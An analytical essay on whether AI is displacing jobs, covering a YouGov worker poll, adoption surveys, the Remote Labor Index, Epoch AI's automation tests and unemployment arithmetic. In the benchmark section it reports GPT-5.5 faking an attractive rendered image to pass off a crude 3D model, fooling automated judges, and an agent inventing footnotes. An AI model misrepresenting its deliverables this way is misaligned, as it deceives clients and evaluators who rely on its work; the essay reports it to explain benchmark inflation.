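The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026 and describes it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and 6% said they had found one that hadn't existed before AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that the first number was so low. His results haven't been peer reviewed, and workers can't always tell why they were dismissed. The poll also left out everyone without a job, the people most likely to have lost one, but even if half of the 6.9 million unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the share would rise only from 3% to about 5%.

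Surveys of AI use are one way to check a forecast early, because employers can't replace staff with systems they don't use. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate it would reach about 45% in May 2030. The share of workers affected is higher, because large firms adopt sooner. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were deploying AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it had no reason to understate the benefits.

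### Whole projects and one person's job

Employment figures show what employers have done, so we need tests on paid work to find out whether AI could do more if employers let it. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as drawing a floor plan, animating an advertisement or designing a ring. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

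*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, and the best agent at the time passed on 2.5% of the projects, about six of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% in July 2026. By October, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic passed on about a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

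Part of the increase comes from a better set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150. The newer agents also had a second AI that criticised their work until the work passed its review. These changes make the scores less comparable, but a company that wanted the work done would also use the better set-up.

The choice of judge matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its verdicts agreed with people's. The automated judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.3%. On one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference. Forecasters who rely on automated grading could therefore unknowingly overestimate AI's progress by nearly a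 factor of three.

The index also doesn't support extending METR's time horizons to other kinds of work. AI was no less likely to succeed on the index's projects when they had taken people longer. It took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music.

Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a profession from start to finish.

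In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho describes a test that was closer to a job. In early 2026, he gave AI agents three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed all three, and he forecast when they would succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for the GATE model | Worked, but gave wrong results | 10% | Late 2027 |
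| Write a newsletter article from given data | So many small errors that he preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Copied the text, made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

This is a good model for a forecast that others can check. It gives specific tasks, a standard (whether he would use the result), and probabilities for a date less than a year away. If AI still fails all three tasks at the end of December, his Brier score will be (0.1² + 0.05² + 0.1²) / 3 ≈ 0.008. If it rebuilds the website but fails the other two, his score will be 0.27, slightly worse than if he had answered 50% for all three. Because he is judging whether AI can do his own job, it would be better if a colleague graded the results.

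Epoch AI has since extended the experiment to six models and eleven tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying 65% of the marking scheme on average. An article that meets about two thirds of its requirements still needs editing. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) says that AI can "not yet" automate work at Epoch AI.

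Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do his three tasks. He argues that if AI learns to prepare questions for a podcast, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people underestimate how far this shift can go, because they notice some parts of a job only once AI has taken over the rest. But he expects the shift to end a handful of years after 2029.

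### Median forecasts and bold ones

These results suggest that AI's capabilities have tended to beat the median forecast, while its effects on employment have lagged behind the boldest forecasts. Both findings are true, but comparing them is unfair because capabilities are measured against cautious forecasts and employment against Amodei's bold ones.

Much of the contrast disappears if we compare forecasts of the same kind. The boldest forecasts of capabilities also gave dates that were too early. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, and AI did not write 90% of Anthropic's code until 8 to 14 months after Amodei's deadline. Cautious forecasts about the economy have done well so far. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected ordinary growth until 2030, and the employment figures do not yet contradict that forecast.

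AI capabilities have fallen between the median and the bold forecasts, and they are still improving quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, above what the earlier trend predicted. Total employment, however, has stayed close to what someone who ignored AI would have forecast. The main exception is beginners in jobs exposed to AI.

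Some economic effects have come quickly. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that actual investment was on course for $650 to $700 billion. He also praises the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made for 2025, whose main error was to expect too little revenue. Matthews works for Cotra's former employer, Open Philanthropy, so he isn't a neutral judge, but investment and revenue are easy to check. So far, though, companies have dismissed far fewer people than bold forecasters expected.

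### If employment responds late

People who expect mass unemployment can reasonably reply to steady employment figures that employment may not fall until AI can do nearly everything, and may then fall quickly. Suppose each job consists of ten tasks, and an employer can do without a person only when AI can do all ten. If AI has mastered each task with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it can do 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the jobs. At 90% it can do about 35% of them, and at 99% about 90%, so more than half of the jobs become automatable between those last two points.

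Recessions could make automation more sudden. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, 2020) found that most of the routine jobs the United States lost disappeared during recessions and didn't come back afterwards. Firms may likewise put off replacing staff with AI until falling sales force them to cut costs.

The calculation exaggerates the delay, because employers can give the remaining tasks to fewer people. Employment should therefore start to fall long before AI has mastered the last task, unless demand grows to match. The reply also lets people who expect stable employment until shortly before the collapse treat every stable month as consistent with their view, so they should say what evidence would change their minds.

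Freelance work should show the effects of automation first. A client who needs a logo can switch to AI immediately, without dismissing anybody or reorganising a department. If AI succeeds on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and freelancers' earnings in those fields hold up for another two years, employers' slowness to adopt AI can't be the explanation. More likely, cheaper work creates enough new demand to sustain earnings, or clients value something the index doesn't measure. If earnings collapse within months, salaried jobs with similar tasks would probably follow.

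If AI is causing the gap that the Stanford economists measure among salaried workers, and a larger decline is coming, the gap should widen and spread to people in their thirties. It should also be larger in firms that have adopted AI than in similar firms that haven't. If interest rates or overhiring caused the gap, young workers' employment should recover as hiring picks up, in firms that have adopted AI as much as in others. After the next recession, we can see whether employers fill the jobs exposed to AI again.

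The later unemployment starts rising, the faster it has to rise to reach Amodei's 10% by May 2030. With today's labour force, 10% means about 17 million people without work, 10 million more than now. That number would have to grow by about 240,000 a month from now on, or by 600,000 a month if it starts growing only in January 2029. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, it grew by about 350,000 a month. If unemployment is still near 4% at the end of 2028, someone who still expects 10% by May 2030 would have to expect a rise almost twice as fast as the one in that crisis.
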